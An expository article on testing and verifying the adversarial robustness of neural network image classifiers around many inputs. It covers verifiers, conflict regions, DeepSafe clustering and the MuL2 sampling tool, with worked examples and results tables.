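# Testing a neural network's robustness around many inputs at once, and what the results show about the whole network

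## What a check around one input shows, and what it means to check many together

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Its designers fit the network's numerical parameters to a collection of labelled examples, the training set, instead of writing the rules themselves. They then measure how often the network gives the right class on a second collection, the test set. Even when a network is highly accurate on the test set, a change that a person would not notice can move an image from the right class to a wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Robustness checks look for adversarial examples close to a chosen input, or try to prove that there are none.

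A robustness check usually covers the area around one input. People who build or approve a network care about many inputs, so they run the check around hundreds or thousands of training and test inputs and then draw conclusions about the robustness of the whole network. How far the results support those conclusions depends first on what a single check shows.

### One input and its neighbourhood

The input to the network N is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the list has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, one grey value per pixel, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network computes one score per class from this list and outputs the class with the highest score, usually written argmax N(x).

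A perturbation is a change δ to the list, and most checks measure its size with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2, while changing one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in both. A radius therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale.

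The neighbourhood of x, also called a ball, contains every input within a chosen radius r of x. For inputs of just two numbers it is a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of methods that guarantee robustness. The local robustness claim is that the network gives the whole neighbourhood the class of its centre. In the form that Downing and Bultan (2025) use in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, with slightly simpler notation, it reads:

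R(N, x, r): for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

A fault is a point x′ in the neighbourhood for which the equation fails. The claim holds exactly when there are no faults.

The formula checks only whether the network gives x and every point around it the same class, not whether that class is correct. If the network puts them all in the same wrong class, the claim is true but useless, which is why analysts centre their neighbourhoods on correctly classified inputs. The choice of r also assumes that every point in the neighbourhood should have the same label as the centre, which the formula cannot test. Downing and Bultan point out that one should expect the class to change under a large enough perturbation.

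A simple example is a classifier that takes one number from 0 to 1 and outputs class A below 0.5 and class B from 0.5 up. The analyst examines the neighbourhoods of six correctly classified inputs, called the reference set. Inputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 have label A, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 have label B. Because each input is a single number, the two norms give the same distances, and each neighbourhood is an interval, cut off at 0 or 1 if it would extend further.

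| Input | Label | Distance to 0.5 | Neighbourhood, r = 0.08 | Robust? | Neighbourhood, r = 0.12 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.4 | 0.02 to 0.18 | yes | 0 to 0.22 | yes |
| 0.3 | A | 0.2 | 0.22 to 0.38 | yes | 0.18 to 0.42 | yes |
| 0.45 | A | 0.05 | 0.37 to 0.53 | no | 0.33 to 0.57 | no |
| 0.6 | B | 0.1 | 0.52 to 0.68 | yes | 0.48 to 0.72 | no |
| 0.8 | B | 0.3 | 0.72 to 0.88 | yes | 0.68 to 0.92 | yes |
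| 0.95 | B | 0.45 | 0.87 to 1 | yes | 0.83 to 1 | yes |

Five of the six inputs are robust at r = 0.08 and four at r = 0.12. An input is robust when the radius is smaller than its distance to the boundary. When the two are equal, the result depends on which side the input is on, because the boundary point 0.5 belongs to class B. The input 0.6 is therefore still robust at r = 0.1, while the neighbourhood of 0.45 at r = 0.05 contains a fault. In an image classifier, nobody can read off the distance, because nobody knows where the boundaries lie in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

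### Searching for a fault, and proving that there is none

Testing means running the network on particular points of the neighbourhood. A tester can draw the points at random, which requires only access to the network's outputs, or use an attack, which is a guided search for misclassified points. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the network's parameters to compute which small change raises the error most, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the neighbourhood if the step has left it, and repeats. If either method finds a misclassified point, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that point. If neither finds one, the neighbourhood may still contain some. For example, around 0.6 at r = 0.12, the faults lie between 0.48 and 0.5 and fill a twelfth of the neighbourhood. Ten random points miss them all with probability (11/12)¹⁰, about 42%, and fifty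 miss them all about 1.3% of the time.

Attacks find faults better than blind sampling does, but they also miss some. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran PGD and an exact method on the same MNIST networks. On a small convolutional network with 4,804 non-linear units, at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, PGD found that 39.22% of test images were misclassified or had a fault. The exact figure was 48.98%, so PGD missed a fault for roughly one test image in ten. For a network of the same design and a radius of 0.1, the gap was much smaller, 4.11% against 4.38%. PGD is an old attack and stronger ones may miss fewer faults, but an attack that finds no fault doesn't prove that none exists.

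A proof has to cover every point in the neighbourhood without running the network on each one. Li and colleagues treat this as a problem of minimising the margin (the correct class's score minus a rival's) over the neighbourhood, for each rival class. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, the correct class scores highest throughout the neighbourhood, so the network is robust there.

Finding the exact minimum is hard because of the network's non-linear units. The most common kind, the ReLU, passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Over a small neighbourhood, the inputs to many units stay on one side of zero, so those units behave like linear functions. The other units are undecided, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative. An exact calculation may have to follow both cases for each of them, which gives up to 2ᵏ combinations for k undecided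 units. Tjeng and colleagues encoded each choice as a variable with the value 0 or 1 and gave the problem to a standard optimisation solver. The number of undecided units affected the solving time more than the size of the network did. Two of their MNIST networks had the same 4,804 units but were trained differently. At radius 0.1, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image for the network with 121 undecided units on average, and 136 seconds for the one with 546.

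Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a neighbourhood robust or finds a fault. Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. An incomplete verifier saves time by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is above zero, the neighbourhood is robust. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the neighbourhood may contain a fault or the bound may be too loose. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes a proof as 1, a fault as −1 and an inconclusive run as 0.

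The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a verifier as sound if it never accepts a case in which the unwanted event occurs, and complete if it never rejects a case in which the event does not occur. Incomplete verifiers are still sound, but they may reject cases in which the event does not occur.

Suppose that on the line from 0 to 1 the margin of class B over class A is x − 0.5, and that an incomplete verifier's bound is always 0.03 below the true minimum margin. Around 0.6, at r = 0.08, the true minimum is 0.02 and the bound is −0.01, so the run is inconclusive although the neighbourhood is robust. Around 0.45, the true minimum margin, now in favour of A, is −0.03 and the bound is −0.06, so that run is also inconclusive, but this neighbourhood does contain a fault. The verifier proves that the other four inputs are robust. If an attack then finds the fault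 near 0.45, the analyst knows that four or five of the six inputs are robust, depending on whether 0.6 is.

The same bracketing works on real networks. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound on the share that is robust, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds can be wide, partly because of the verifier. In the paper's introductory example, on MNIST, at most 48% of the inputs could be robust, and one relatively tight incomplete verifier proved 22%. Running a verifier that needs less computation first, and the tight one only on the remaining inputs, raised the proved share for the same network to 36%, because the tight verifier often failed to finish its calculation and the two verifiers succeeded on different inputs. A low proved share is therefore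 weak evidence of a fragile network, at least when it comes from a single incomplete verifier.

Complete verifiers can also leave inputs undecided when they run under a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first in that year's competition, on six convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. They used 10,000 test images for each network. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and were checked at L-infinity radii of 2/255 or 8/255. The other two classify TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and were checked at 1/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, just under 5%, ended without a verdict. The highest timeout rate was 14.33%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network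 at 2/255. The tool proved 60.28% of that network's test images robust, so the true figure could be as high as 74.61%.

A verifier's proof can also be wrong, because verifiers are software and have bugs. In the competition a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. A tool still at an early stage gave 955 such answers, the fourth-place tool gave 94 and the winner gave 1. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a fault to supply a counterexample, and they run the network on it. They have no comparably simple check for a report of robustness, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal. Rounding is a smaller source of doubt, because many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact real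 numbers when it actually runs in finite precision, so the two can disagree very close to a boundary.

### The next input needs its own check

Suppose we have a correct proof that 0.3 is robust at r = 0.08. The proof depends only on how the classifier behaves between 0.22 and 0.38, so it would also hold for any other classifier that agrees with this one on that interval. It doesn't show whether 0.45 is robust. In fact 0.45 is not robust, even though it has the same label as 0.3 and is the closest to it of all the inputs in the reference set. Likewise, the fault near 0.45 doesn't affect whether 0.8 is robust.

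In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the L-infinity distance from every MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.33 apart. Neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 around these images therefore don't overlap. The verdicts may still be correlated, since they all depend on the same network parameters, but using that correlation requires a statistical inference, with assumptions about where the inputs come from.

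Downing and Bultan start from this limitation. A single input, they argue, may not give enough information to generalise to the full network, and so they define a claim about a set of inputs, which they call multi-robustness. For a reference set I the joint robustness claim is:

R(N, I, r): for all x in I, for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

The first "for all" runs over the inputs in the reference set and the second over the points around each of them. For a finite set x₁, …, xₘ the formula abbreviates "R(N, x₁, r) and R(N, x₂, r) and … and R(N, xₘ, r)". It is the conjunction of the local claims and contains nothing else. Six separate runs of a single-input verifier, in any order and on six different computers, settle it for the example on the line. It is false at r = 0.08 on account of 0.45 alone, false at r = 0.12 on account of 0.45 and 0.6, and true at r = 0.04.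 (Global robustness, a far more demanding property, replaces I by the whole input space.)

The joint claim is rather blunt because it is either true or false as a whole. Adding inputs or enlarging the radius can only make it harder to satisfy, and one fault near any input makes it false. The most robust network that Tjeng and colleagues examined, a larger convolutional network for MNIST at radius 0.1, misclassified 1.19% of the test images, and at least another 1.54% were classified correctly but had a fault nearby. The joint claim over all its correctly classified test images is false, as it is for much worse networks, so practitioners report the separate verdicts or the share of inputs that pass.

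The argument about generalising is a good reason to check many inputs, but not to check them together, because checking each input separately also shows whether the network is robust around all of them. A joint analysis needs some further justification, and the literature offers three quite different ones under much the same name.

### Three senses of "together"

One way to check many inputs together is to share computation between the checks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen define group local robustness verification as deciding, for every input in a set, whether its neighbourhood is robust, in as little total time as possible. This gives one verdict per input, just as checking them one by one would. Their complete verifier, BaVerLy, groups inputs on which the network performs similar calculations and carries out part of the proof once for the whole group. On fully connected and convolutional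 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as one-by-one verification. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6.

Such gains depend on the network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related technique for incomplete verifiers, which reuses intermediate results from one proof in later ones. They found settings in which it was very unlikely to save any time. Their queries were variations on a single image, such as different choices of which pixels may change, so computation can be shared even when there is only one input. Sharing doesn't change the verdicts, so it supports no new kind of claim about the network, but it allows a larger reference set for the same amount of computation.

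In the second sense, checking inputs together can change the verdicts. Downing and Bultan use the labels of other inputs to judge whether an apparent fault is real. A single-input check around 0.45 at r = 0.08 counts the point 0.525 as a fault because the classifier puts it in class B. But 0.525 also lies within 0.08 of 0.6, whose correct label is B, so an analyst who knows both labels has reason to doubt that class B is a mistake there. A loop over separate checks never makes that comparison. The claim under test is then weaker than the conjunction of the single-input claims, because it does not count such points as faults where the neighbourhoods of differently labelled inputs overlap. It also cannot be stated for one input without naming the others.

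In the third sense, an attacker has to add the same perturbation to every input. The joint claim instead allows each input its own worst perturbation, and one that causes a fault at one input may be harmless at another. At r = 0.12, both 0.45 and 0.6 fail their local checks, but 0.45 changes class only if it is shifted up by at least 0.05, and 0.6 only if it is shifted down by more than 0.1. No single shift can do both, so a shared perturbation can change the class of at most one of the six inputs, while separate perturbations can change two.

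Checking each input separately loses that information, because each check is done without regard to the perturbation used in the others. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) therefore treats the problem as a property of k runs of the network at once, and calls for a verifier that can use the dependency between the perturbed inputs. Most verification work is about single inputs, as *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) observes. Single-input results are still somewhat useful against a shared perturbation. A locally robust input keeps its class under any change within the radius, so the number of inputs that fail their local checks is an upper bound on the number whose class one shared perturbation can change, though the actual number may be much lower.

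## When neighbourhoods of differently labelled inputs overlap

The joint claim cannot hold when the neighbourhoods of two differently labelled inputs overlap. On the line from 0 to 1, at r = 0.08, the neighbourhood of 0.45 (label A) ends at 0.53 and the neighbourhood of 0.6 (label B) starts at 0.52. Between 0.52 and 0.53, the local claim for 0.45 requires class A and the local claim for 0.6 requires class B, so no classifier can satisfy both.

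The same happens with any two correctly classified inputs x and y that have different labels and are at most 2r apart. Their midpoint z (for images, the pixel-by-pixel average) is within r of both, so the joint claim requires argmax N(z) to equal two different classes, argmax N(x) and argmax N(y). One such pair in the reference set makes the joint claim false for every classifier that gets both inputs right. A negative result can therefore come entirely from the choice of inputs and radius, and carry no information about the network.

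### The conflict region

Downing and Bultan call the overlap a robustness conflict region. They argue that a classifier with more than one class has to change its answer somewhere. Nobody knows where the correct boundary lies, or there would be no need to train a network, but the labels of the training and test inputs give some evidence. The correct class has to change somewhere between an input with label A and a nearby input with label B, so a change in the network's answer there may be right. Their tool therefore discards a misclassified point if it lies within r of two reference inputs with different labels.

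Downing and Bultan do not write out the weaker claim that this procedure tests. If C(I, r) is the set of all points within r of two differently labelled inputs in I, the claim is:

R′(N, I, r): for all x in I, for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and x′ not in C(I, r), argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

In the example at r = 0.08, the conflict region is [0.52, 0.53], so the points in [0.5, 0.52) are still faults of the input 0.45, and R′ is false.

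At r = 0.12, R′ is true. The overlap now runs from 0.48 to 0.57, which includes every fault of 0.45 (0.5 to 0.57) and every fault of 0.6 (0.48 up to 0.5). Adding an input can have the same effect. If r stays at 0.08 and a seventh input, 0.55 with label B, is added, its neighbourhood runs from 0.47 to 0.63, and all the remaining faults fall into the enlarged conflict region. Unlike the joint claim, R′ can therefore become easier to satisfy when the radius or the reference set grows. Passing at a large radius is not necessarily a stricter standard than passing at a small one, so comparing two networks requires the same inputs and the same radius for both.

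The exclusion is also broader than the argument for it justifies. At a point in the overlap between a cat and a dog, the argument supports allowing the answers "cat" and "dog", but the rule depends only on where the point lies, so it would also allow "lorry". A stricter rule would accept, at each point of the overlap, only the labels of the reference inputs within r of that point. It would reject "lorry" and would agree with R′ outside the overlap.

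### How many reported faults lie in the overlap

Downing and Bultan measured the effect of the exclusion in 20-minute runs on three image classifiers. They used much larger radii than in their main tests so that more neighbourhoods would overlap.

| Network | Dataset | L2 radius, main tests | L2 radius, these runs | Reported faults | In conflict regions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 4 | 11 | 15,573 | 279 | 1.8% |
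| LeNet5 | MNIST | 4 | 11 | 12,098 | 342 | 2.8% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3,500 | 5,158 | 184 | 3.6% |

They do not give the number of reference inputs for these runs; the main tests used 1,000 per network.

The raised radii are very large. The MNIST radii must be on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 the closest two MNIST test images would differ by 84 in at least one pixel, and neighbourhoods of radius 11 around them could not meet. On the scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 11 equals a change of 0.39 to each of the 784 pixels. The CIFAR-10 radius must be on the scale from 0 to 255, where 3,500 equals a change of 63 to each of an image's 3,072 numbers. Even at these radii, the exclusion removed fewer than 4% of the reported faults. It probably matters less at the radii of the main tests, where there are fewer overlaps.

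The other 96 to 98% are not necessarily all real errors. The share also depends on how the tool picks its points, which it does at random on the surface of each neighbourhood. Suppose y is at distance d from x. A point on the surface of x's neighbourhood is within r of y only if the angle θ between its direction and the direction of y satisfies cos θ ≥ d/(2r). When d equals r, the angle has to be at most 60 degrees. On a line, one of the two possible directions qualifies. In 784 dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.036 in size, so a cosine of 0.5, about fourteen times that, practically never occurs. The tool's preferred setting makes overlaps less rare, because it resets any pixel outside the permitted range to the edge of that range, which brings the point closer to every valid image. Still, a random search mostly misses the overlaps, and an attack that moves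 towards another class might land in them far more often.

Checking whether a point lies near other inputs takes longer than running the network on it, so it is more efficient to test points first and discard them afterwards. On LeNet5, this order left 11,756 faults after the exclusion, against 6,826 when the tool checked the distances first. Downing and Bultan also tried discarding points that lie near two inputs with the same label. They write that this has no effect on the number of false positives, but their own counts fell from 279 to 61 on LeNet1 and from 342 to 69 on LeNet5. Many of these points were probably close to several inputs at once, some with the same label and some with different ones.

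### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

Conflict regions occur only where differently labelled inputs are close to each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between such inputs in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The last column gives half the smallest distance, which is the radius at which neighbourhoods of differently labelled images first touch.

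| Dataset | Usual radius in experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First overlap among training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images, for reasons discussed below. At the usual radii, the neighbourhoods of differently labelled training images never overlap, so R′ excludes nothing and is the same as the joint claim. Yang and colleagues did not compare test images with each other, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did so for MNIST. They measured a smallest distance of 0.33, so no neighbourhoods of radius below 0.165 overlap there.

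Neither measurement shows whether neighbourhoods of differently labelled inputs overlap in Downing and Bultan's L2 tests. Two images that are 0.737 apart in L-infinity are at least 0.737 apart in L2, but this rules out an overlap only for L2 radii below 0.369, and the main MNIST tests used a radius of 4.

A classifier's boundary must lie somewhere, but that justifies very few faults when the classes are well separated, because the boundary can lie in the gap between them. In the example, the inputs 0.45 and 0.6 are 0.15 apart, so their neighbourhoods do not meet at r = 0.07. The classifier still has faults between 0.5 and 0.52, whereas one with its boundary at 0.525 would have none.

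Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input of class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. After a move of less than r, it is still less than r from A and more than r from all the others, so the classifier still answers A. The proof applies only if the separation holds for every input that could occur, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues accept this limit and infer only that images of different classes that lie close together are too rare to have turned up in the test sets.

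Their experiments suggest that real networks can represent such classifiers. To show that a solution exists, they deliberately gave networks an unfair advantage by training them with access to the test images. Under a PGD attack, these networks correctly classified 99.98% of MNIST test images at radius 0.1 and 99.99% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.031. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training correctly classified 93.81% of the test images without an attack and 0.00% under the same kind of attack. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, so none of those faults lies within 0.031 of a differently labelled training image, where the conflict region could have explained it.

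Yang and colleagues left out images whose labels conflicted with those of identical or very similar images. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5. It also contains two very similar pictures labelled 5 and 1, and the one labelled 1 is plainly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog. Exact duplicates do little harm here, because a network gives both copies the same answer and at most one copy can count as correctly classified. A mislabelled picture that is merely similar to a correctly labelled one does more harm. If the network has learned the wrong label, the picture enters the reference set and its neighbourhood overlaps with that of the correctly labelled picture, which hides points where the network is wrong. This is quite likely with training inputs. The SVHN network that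 Yang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached a training accuracy of 100.00% to two decimals, so it had learned nearly every label in the set, right or wrong.

### When the true class changes and the network's answer does not

A neighbourhood can cross the true boundary without overlapping any other neighbourhood. Suppose that in the example the true boundary lies at 0.58, so the classifier is wrong about every point from 0.5 up to 0.58. All six labels are still correct. At r = 0.08, the neighbourhood of 0.6 runs from 0.52 to 0.68, the classifier puts all of it in class B, and a verifier correctly proves the input robust. But the points from 0.52 up to 0.58 belong to class A, and the conflict region covers only those up to 0.53. For the rest, the proof shows that the classifier assigns class B, which is wrong.

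Robustness checks count only a change in the network's answer as a fault, so they miss errors where a perturbation changes the true class but the answer stays the same. A network that is very insensitive to its input will make more of these errors while scoring better on the check. A larger radius makes the problem worse. On MNIST, at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every neighbourhood contains the uniformly mid-grey image, because every possible pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. A proof that a network is robust at that radius around an image of a 3 would also prove that it classifies a blank grey square as a 3.

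The conflict region offers only partial protection, since it depends on the reference set containing an input on the other side of the boundary. With a few hundred inputs in a space of hundreds of dimensions, most stretches of the true boundary will have no labelled input nearby. The separation of the datasets doesn't help either, because it shows only that no dataset image of another class lies within the usual radius. Other possible images within that radius could still have a different true class.

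### DeepSafe: regions built from clusters

A fixed radius does not depend on how the labelled inputs are spread out. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead groups nearby inputs that share a label into clusters, then defines and verifies one region per cluster.

DeepSafe begins with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest group centre, recomputes each centre as the average of the points in its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. DeepSafe sets k to the number of labels. If a group contains more than one label, DeepSafe runs k-means again inside that group and keeps splitting until every group has a single label.

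Each cluster then defines a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. Gopinath and colleagues chose the average over the maximum because the edge of a cluster may lie close to another class, and they note that the smaller radius can also remove overlaps between clusters with different labels. They share Downing and Bultan's concern about the border between two classes, where they think it often makes no sense to search for faults. Their working hypothesis is that the cluster's label is the true class of every point in the ball.

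Reluplex, a complete verifier, checks the other labels one at a time. For each, it searches the ball for a point where that label scores at least as high as the cluster's own. If there is no such point, the region is safe against that label, a property that Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. They suggest that for a network that reads traffic lights, a guarantee that green is never misread as red may matter even if green is sometimes misread as yellow.

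On the six inputs of the example, k-means can separate the two labels at the first attempt. The A cluster is centred at 0.283, and its inputs lie an average of 0.122 from the centre, so its region runs from 0.161 to 0.406. The B region runs from 0.661 to 0.906. A verifier proves both regions safe. The A region includes the points between 0.18 and 0.22, which no single-input check at r = 0.08 covered. But it leaves out 0.45, which belongs to the cluster, so the method misses the fault next to that input.

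Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepSafe on two networks. One was part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and chooses one of five turning instructions. From 2,662,704 labelled inputs, the method formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member, about 375 inputs each on average, and 146 with just one. Reluplex ran on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster:

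- For 18 clusters, it proved the region safe against every other label.
- For 9, it proved safety against some labels and ran out of time on the rest.
- For 3, it ran out of time on all of them.
- For 6, it found points with the wrong label.

These results cover 36 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues give no outcome for the other four. For the six clusters with apparent faults, the networks' developers added the criterion that a valid fault should share its heading and speed values with nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Two further searches with this criterion found faults in four of the six clusters. The experts accepted these faults as genuine but considered them borderline and of little importance.

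Each of the 18 proofs covers only part of its ACAS Xu cluster, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge. The method formed the clusters with L2 distance, but Reluplex can handle only L1, the sum of the absolute changes. An L1 ball fits inside the L2 ball of the same radius, and in five dimensions it fills about 5% of the volume.

The other network classified MNIST digits. Its 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters of more than one image, averaging about 13 images each, and left 3,029 single images, which define no region because their average distance is zero. Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters and found none of their regions safe. In eight of them it found a fault for every other label, and in the remaining two for every label except the one that scored lowest at the centre. Gopinath and colleagues do not give the radii of these clusters, so readers cannot compare the result with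 a check at a fixed radius.

These experiments examined only forty clusters, about half a percent of those in the ACAS Xu data, and the researchers chose the densest because their hypothesis is most plausible there. At 12 hours each, all 7,100 larger clusters could take nearly ten years on one machine, although separate clusters can run in parallel and later verifiers are faster. The abstract of the conference version, by Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018), also called *DeepSafe*, presents the method as a way to assess a network's overall robustness, which is a lot to infer from such a small and favourable sample. Downing and Bultan add that the clustering struggles to scale to domains as large as MNIST, and the 3,029 images left on their own support this.

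Unlike a list of verdicts on single inputs, a verified region can cover new inputs that fall between the old ones. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* suggests using such regions as guards during operation, so that a controller can tell whether the network's behaviour is known for the part of the space containing the current input. The guard would be only as reliable as the hypothesis about the true class. Gopinath and colleagues list "invalid safety regions" among the threats to their results. In such a region, the network may give every point the cluster's label even though some of the points belong to another class. They expect this where the training data are not representative enough, and a verifier cannot detect it because the cluster's label is the only information it uses about the true class.

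## Finding faults by sampling around many inputs

DeepSafe's verifier had to analyze the network's internal calculations, so its proofs covered only small regions of small networks. Sampling needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on large networks and networks whose parameters the tester cannot see. Downing and Bultan built MuL2 (short for "Multi L2 Robustness"), a sampling tool for joint robustness claims. It draws random points at a fixed L2 distance from the inputs in the reference set and records those the network misclassifies.

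### How MuL2 finds a fault

For an input x with n numbers and a radius r, MuL2 takes five steps:

1. It draws n random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. Together they give a random direction, and all directions are equally likely.
2. If a pixel of x is already at the edge of the permitted range and its random number would push it over, MuL2 reverses the sign of that number. A black pixel, for example, can only get brighter.
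3. It rescales the n numbers so that their Euclidean length is r, and adds them to x.
4. If the change has still pushed some pixels out of range, MuL2 either rejects the whole point or clamps those pixels, which means resetting each one to the nearest permitted value.
5. It runs the network on the point. If the class differs from that of x, the point is a fault, and MuL2 keeps it unless it lies in a conflict region.

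For example, suppose an image x has three pixels with the values 0, 0.5 and 0.95, the radius is 0.28, and the random numbers are −0.6, 1.2 and 0.4. The first pixel is black, so MuL2 turns −0.6 into 0.6. The length of (0.6, 1.2, 0.4) is 1.4, so MuL2 multiplies each number by 0.28/1.4 = 0.2 to get the changes 0.12, 0.24 and 0.08. The new image is (0.12, 0.74, 1.03), and its third pixel is out of range. With rejection, MuL2 discards the image and draws another. With clamping, it tests (0.12, 0.74, 1), which is 0.273 from x instead of 0.28.

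Clamping never moves a point further from x, so the point stays inside the neighbourhood and a fault found there is a counterexample to the claim. But clamping makes some points more likely than others, because it moves every point outside the range to the edge. Rejecting those points instead keeps all permitted points on the surface equally likely.

Rejection can waste many points, because a single pixel out of range disqualifies the whole point. At radius 4, the typical change to an MNIST pixel is 4/√784, or about 0.14, so a pixel with the value 0.05 falls below zero in about 36% of draws. With ten such pixels in an image, only about 1% of draws are kept. In Downing and Bultan's MNIST runs, rejection discarded about 98.5% of the points. On CIFAR-10, where the typical change was less than 2 on a scale of 255, it discarded about 46%.

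### Sampling on the surface

Points far from an input are more likely to be misclassified than points close to it, so MuL2 samples only the surface of the neighbourhood. For comparison, Downing and Bultan also tested a version that samples the whole ball. The two versions should behave much alike, because in many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the n-th power of its radius. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the share of a ball of radius 4 that lies within 3.99 of the centre is therefore

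(3.99 / 4)⁷⁸⁴ = 0.9975⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.14

The other 86% lies in an outer shell only 0.01 thick. In two dimensions, the same shell would hold 0.5% of the area.

### Counting faults and kinds of fault

Downing and Bultan report two measures. The fault count is the number of misclassified points found. The fault coverage is the number of different kinds of mistake among them, where a kind is a pair of classes: the correct one and the one that the network gave instead. Both can be read from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts the tested points by these two classes. Here is an invented example for a network that recognises three animals:

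| Network's answer | Points around cats | Points around dogs | Points around rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| rabbit | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The diagonal cells (95, 100 and 98) hold the points that kept the right class. The other cells hold the faults. They add up to 7, which is the fault count, and two of them are nonzero, so the fault coverage is 2. With K classes, the coverage can be at most K(K − 1), which is 6 here and 90 for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

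### Two hours on three networks

The main experiment used the LeNet1, LeNet5 and ResNet20 networks from the conflict-region runs, but with smaller radii. For each network, Downing and Bultan picked 1,000 correctly classified inputs at random, the same 1,000 for both LeNets, and ran each version of the tool for two hours. The table gives the fault count, with fault coverage in brackets.

| Version of the tool | LeNet1, MNIST, r = 4 | LeNet5, MNIST, r = 4 | ResNet20, CIFAR-10, r = 100 |
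|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball, no range handling | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1,186 (25) |
| Surface, no range handling | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1,173 (26) |
| Whole ball, rejection | 4,477 (20) | 122 (5) | 1,188 (28) |
| Surface, rejection | 4,897 (20) | 123 (5) | 1,242 (27) |
| Whole ball, clamping | 10,665 (57) | 534 (17) | 1,561 (27) |
| Surface, clamping | 10,798 (56) | 554 (16) | 1,655 (29) |

Without range handling, the MNIST runs found nothing because every sampled point was invalid. An MNIST image has hundreds of black pixels, and each had an even chance of falling below zero, outside the valid range.

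Clamping made the largest difference. Compared with rejection, it multiplied the surface version's fault count by 2.2 on LeNet1, 4.5 on LeNet5 and 1.3 on ResNet20. On the two MNIST networks, it also roughly tripled the number of kinds of fault. Downing and Bultan prefer to combine surface sampling with clamping, but with clamping, surface sampling added only 1% to 6% to the fault count and lowered the coverage by one on both LeNets. Differences as small as those on the LeNets could easily be due to chance.

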